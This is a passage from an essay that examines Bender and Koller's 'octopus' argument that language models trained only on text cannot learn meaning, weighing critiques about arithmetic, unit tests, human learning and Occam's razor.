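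In the story, "only form" has a definite sense because the octopus receives only telegraph signals. The phrase is less clear when applied to a real machine. Bender and Koller imagine a language model that trains on all the Java programs on the website GitHub, without ever seeing one run, and then has to run one. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which record the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these. They reply that its developer must first have enabled it to recognise and interpret unit tests, so it would be learning from more than form. But the tests are themselves text, and ordinary writing also contains sums with their answers and reports of what happened to people who met bears, so it is hard to say where form ends.

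The general claim is modest. For every system trained only on form, there is some test that it fails and people pass, but the test may differ from system to system. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, stresses that this claim is weak because it doesn't identify the test. In an appendix, Bender and Koller named one. They asked GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to continue the words "Three plus five equals". Its answers included "seven" and "six", followed by unrelated stories. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. Their general argument doesn't support this step from failing some test to failing this particular one.

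#### Arithmetic, brains and bears

Machines can learn arithmetic from text. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried the arithmetic questions on GPT-3, the next model in the series, and it got them right. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, cites a 2023 study in which small transformers learned to add. He thinks Bender and Koller's prediction failed because they gave too little weight to inductive biases that help a learner build a model of the world behind the data. They had argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies if it didn't learn meaning, but a system that has learned to carry digits doesn't need to memorise sums.

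GPT-2's mistakes were also poor evidence of what it could do. As Michael explains, its training rewarded plausible continuations of web text, not correct ones. "Pigs fly" may be a more likely phrase than "pigs walk" because people seldom mention that pigs walk, so a model that writes something false may still have learned the truth.

Bender and Koller's reasoning might also seem to imply that people can't learn meanings, because a brain receives only nerve impulses, not the objects that cause them. They have a good answer, which is that children learn language by interacting with people and things. They cite Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television and didn't learn German. In another study, infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a person spoke to them, but not when they heard Mandarin on television or radio.

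These findings show a real difference between a child and the octopus. But Bender and Koller add that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form alone, because children don't. They are inferring a general requirement from the human case, much as someone might once have inferred from birds that flight requires flapping. A machine can also read far more words than any child hears, and may be able to learn from them what a child learns in other ways.

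People do no better than the octopus when they have only the same data. Bender and Koller cite Harnad's observation that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, so their argument doesn't hold machines to a higher standard on this point. The bear example is less fair as a test of performance, because someone who has never seen a bear might also give poor advice. Critics asked what would follow if B had never heard of bears. Michael thinks such questions miss the point, because the story is meant to illustrate what the octopus lacks, not to test it.

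#### How much the argument covers

The argument covers every system trained only to predict text, whatever its architecture, but no others. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or with records of interaction. They also say language models might be important parts of a machine that fully understands language. Even if they are right about the octopus, a robot with a camera could be an AGI. Anyone who cites them to show that no machine could be an AGI makes a scope shift.

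An observation that would count against them is harder to find. They discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without paired translations. They admit that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding.

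The same thing happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that Michael discusses. In 2015, one of its proposers was asked what it would mean if a statistical system passed, and she answered that the test would then not be what they had thought. Her caution was justified, because later systems scored over 90% partly by using unintended clues in the questions. But Michael notes that someone who always gives this answer could not be persuaded by any evidence. The claim about performance can be tested, as the case of arithmetic shows, but no output could refute the claim about meaning if one treats every success as manipulation of form.

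#### Astronomers and maps

Guerzhoy's main reply is that scientists have often been in the octopus's position. Astronomers watched lights move across the sky long before they knew why, and they couldn't experiment on the lights. Johannes Kepler worked largely with Tycho Brahe's observations. In such cases it helps to apply Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two theories is preferable if all else is equal. The octopus could likewise look for the simplest theory of the world above the sea that explains the messages.

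Guerzhoy asks his students how the octopus might use the tides. It can feel them, so it might notice that certain words come and go with the same rhythm, and work from there to conversations about the moon and gravity. If we forbid such clues, it might use mathematical and physical constants such as π in a similar way. He claims only that nobody has given a clear reason to think this impossible in principle, not that it would succeed.

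Bender and Koller could answer that Kepler knew what Brahe's figures were about, while the octopus doesn't know that the clicks on the cable are about anything. Even a perfect theory of how the words relate to one another would not let it pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Bender made a similar point in a discussion that Michael quotes, where she said the story was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and therefore from that of language models, rather than to settle whether the octopus could fool A.

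This is their best answer, and it is right about reference. Someone who studies an underground map in an unknown script can work out which stations are interchanges and how many stops separate any two of them, but not where in the world any station is. If they then arrive in the city and recognise two or three stations, they can place all the others. Similarly, a system that had learned only from text might need very little contact with the world, perhaps a few captioned photographs, to connect most of its words to things. We need experiments to find out how little, because a definition of meaning can't settle it.
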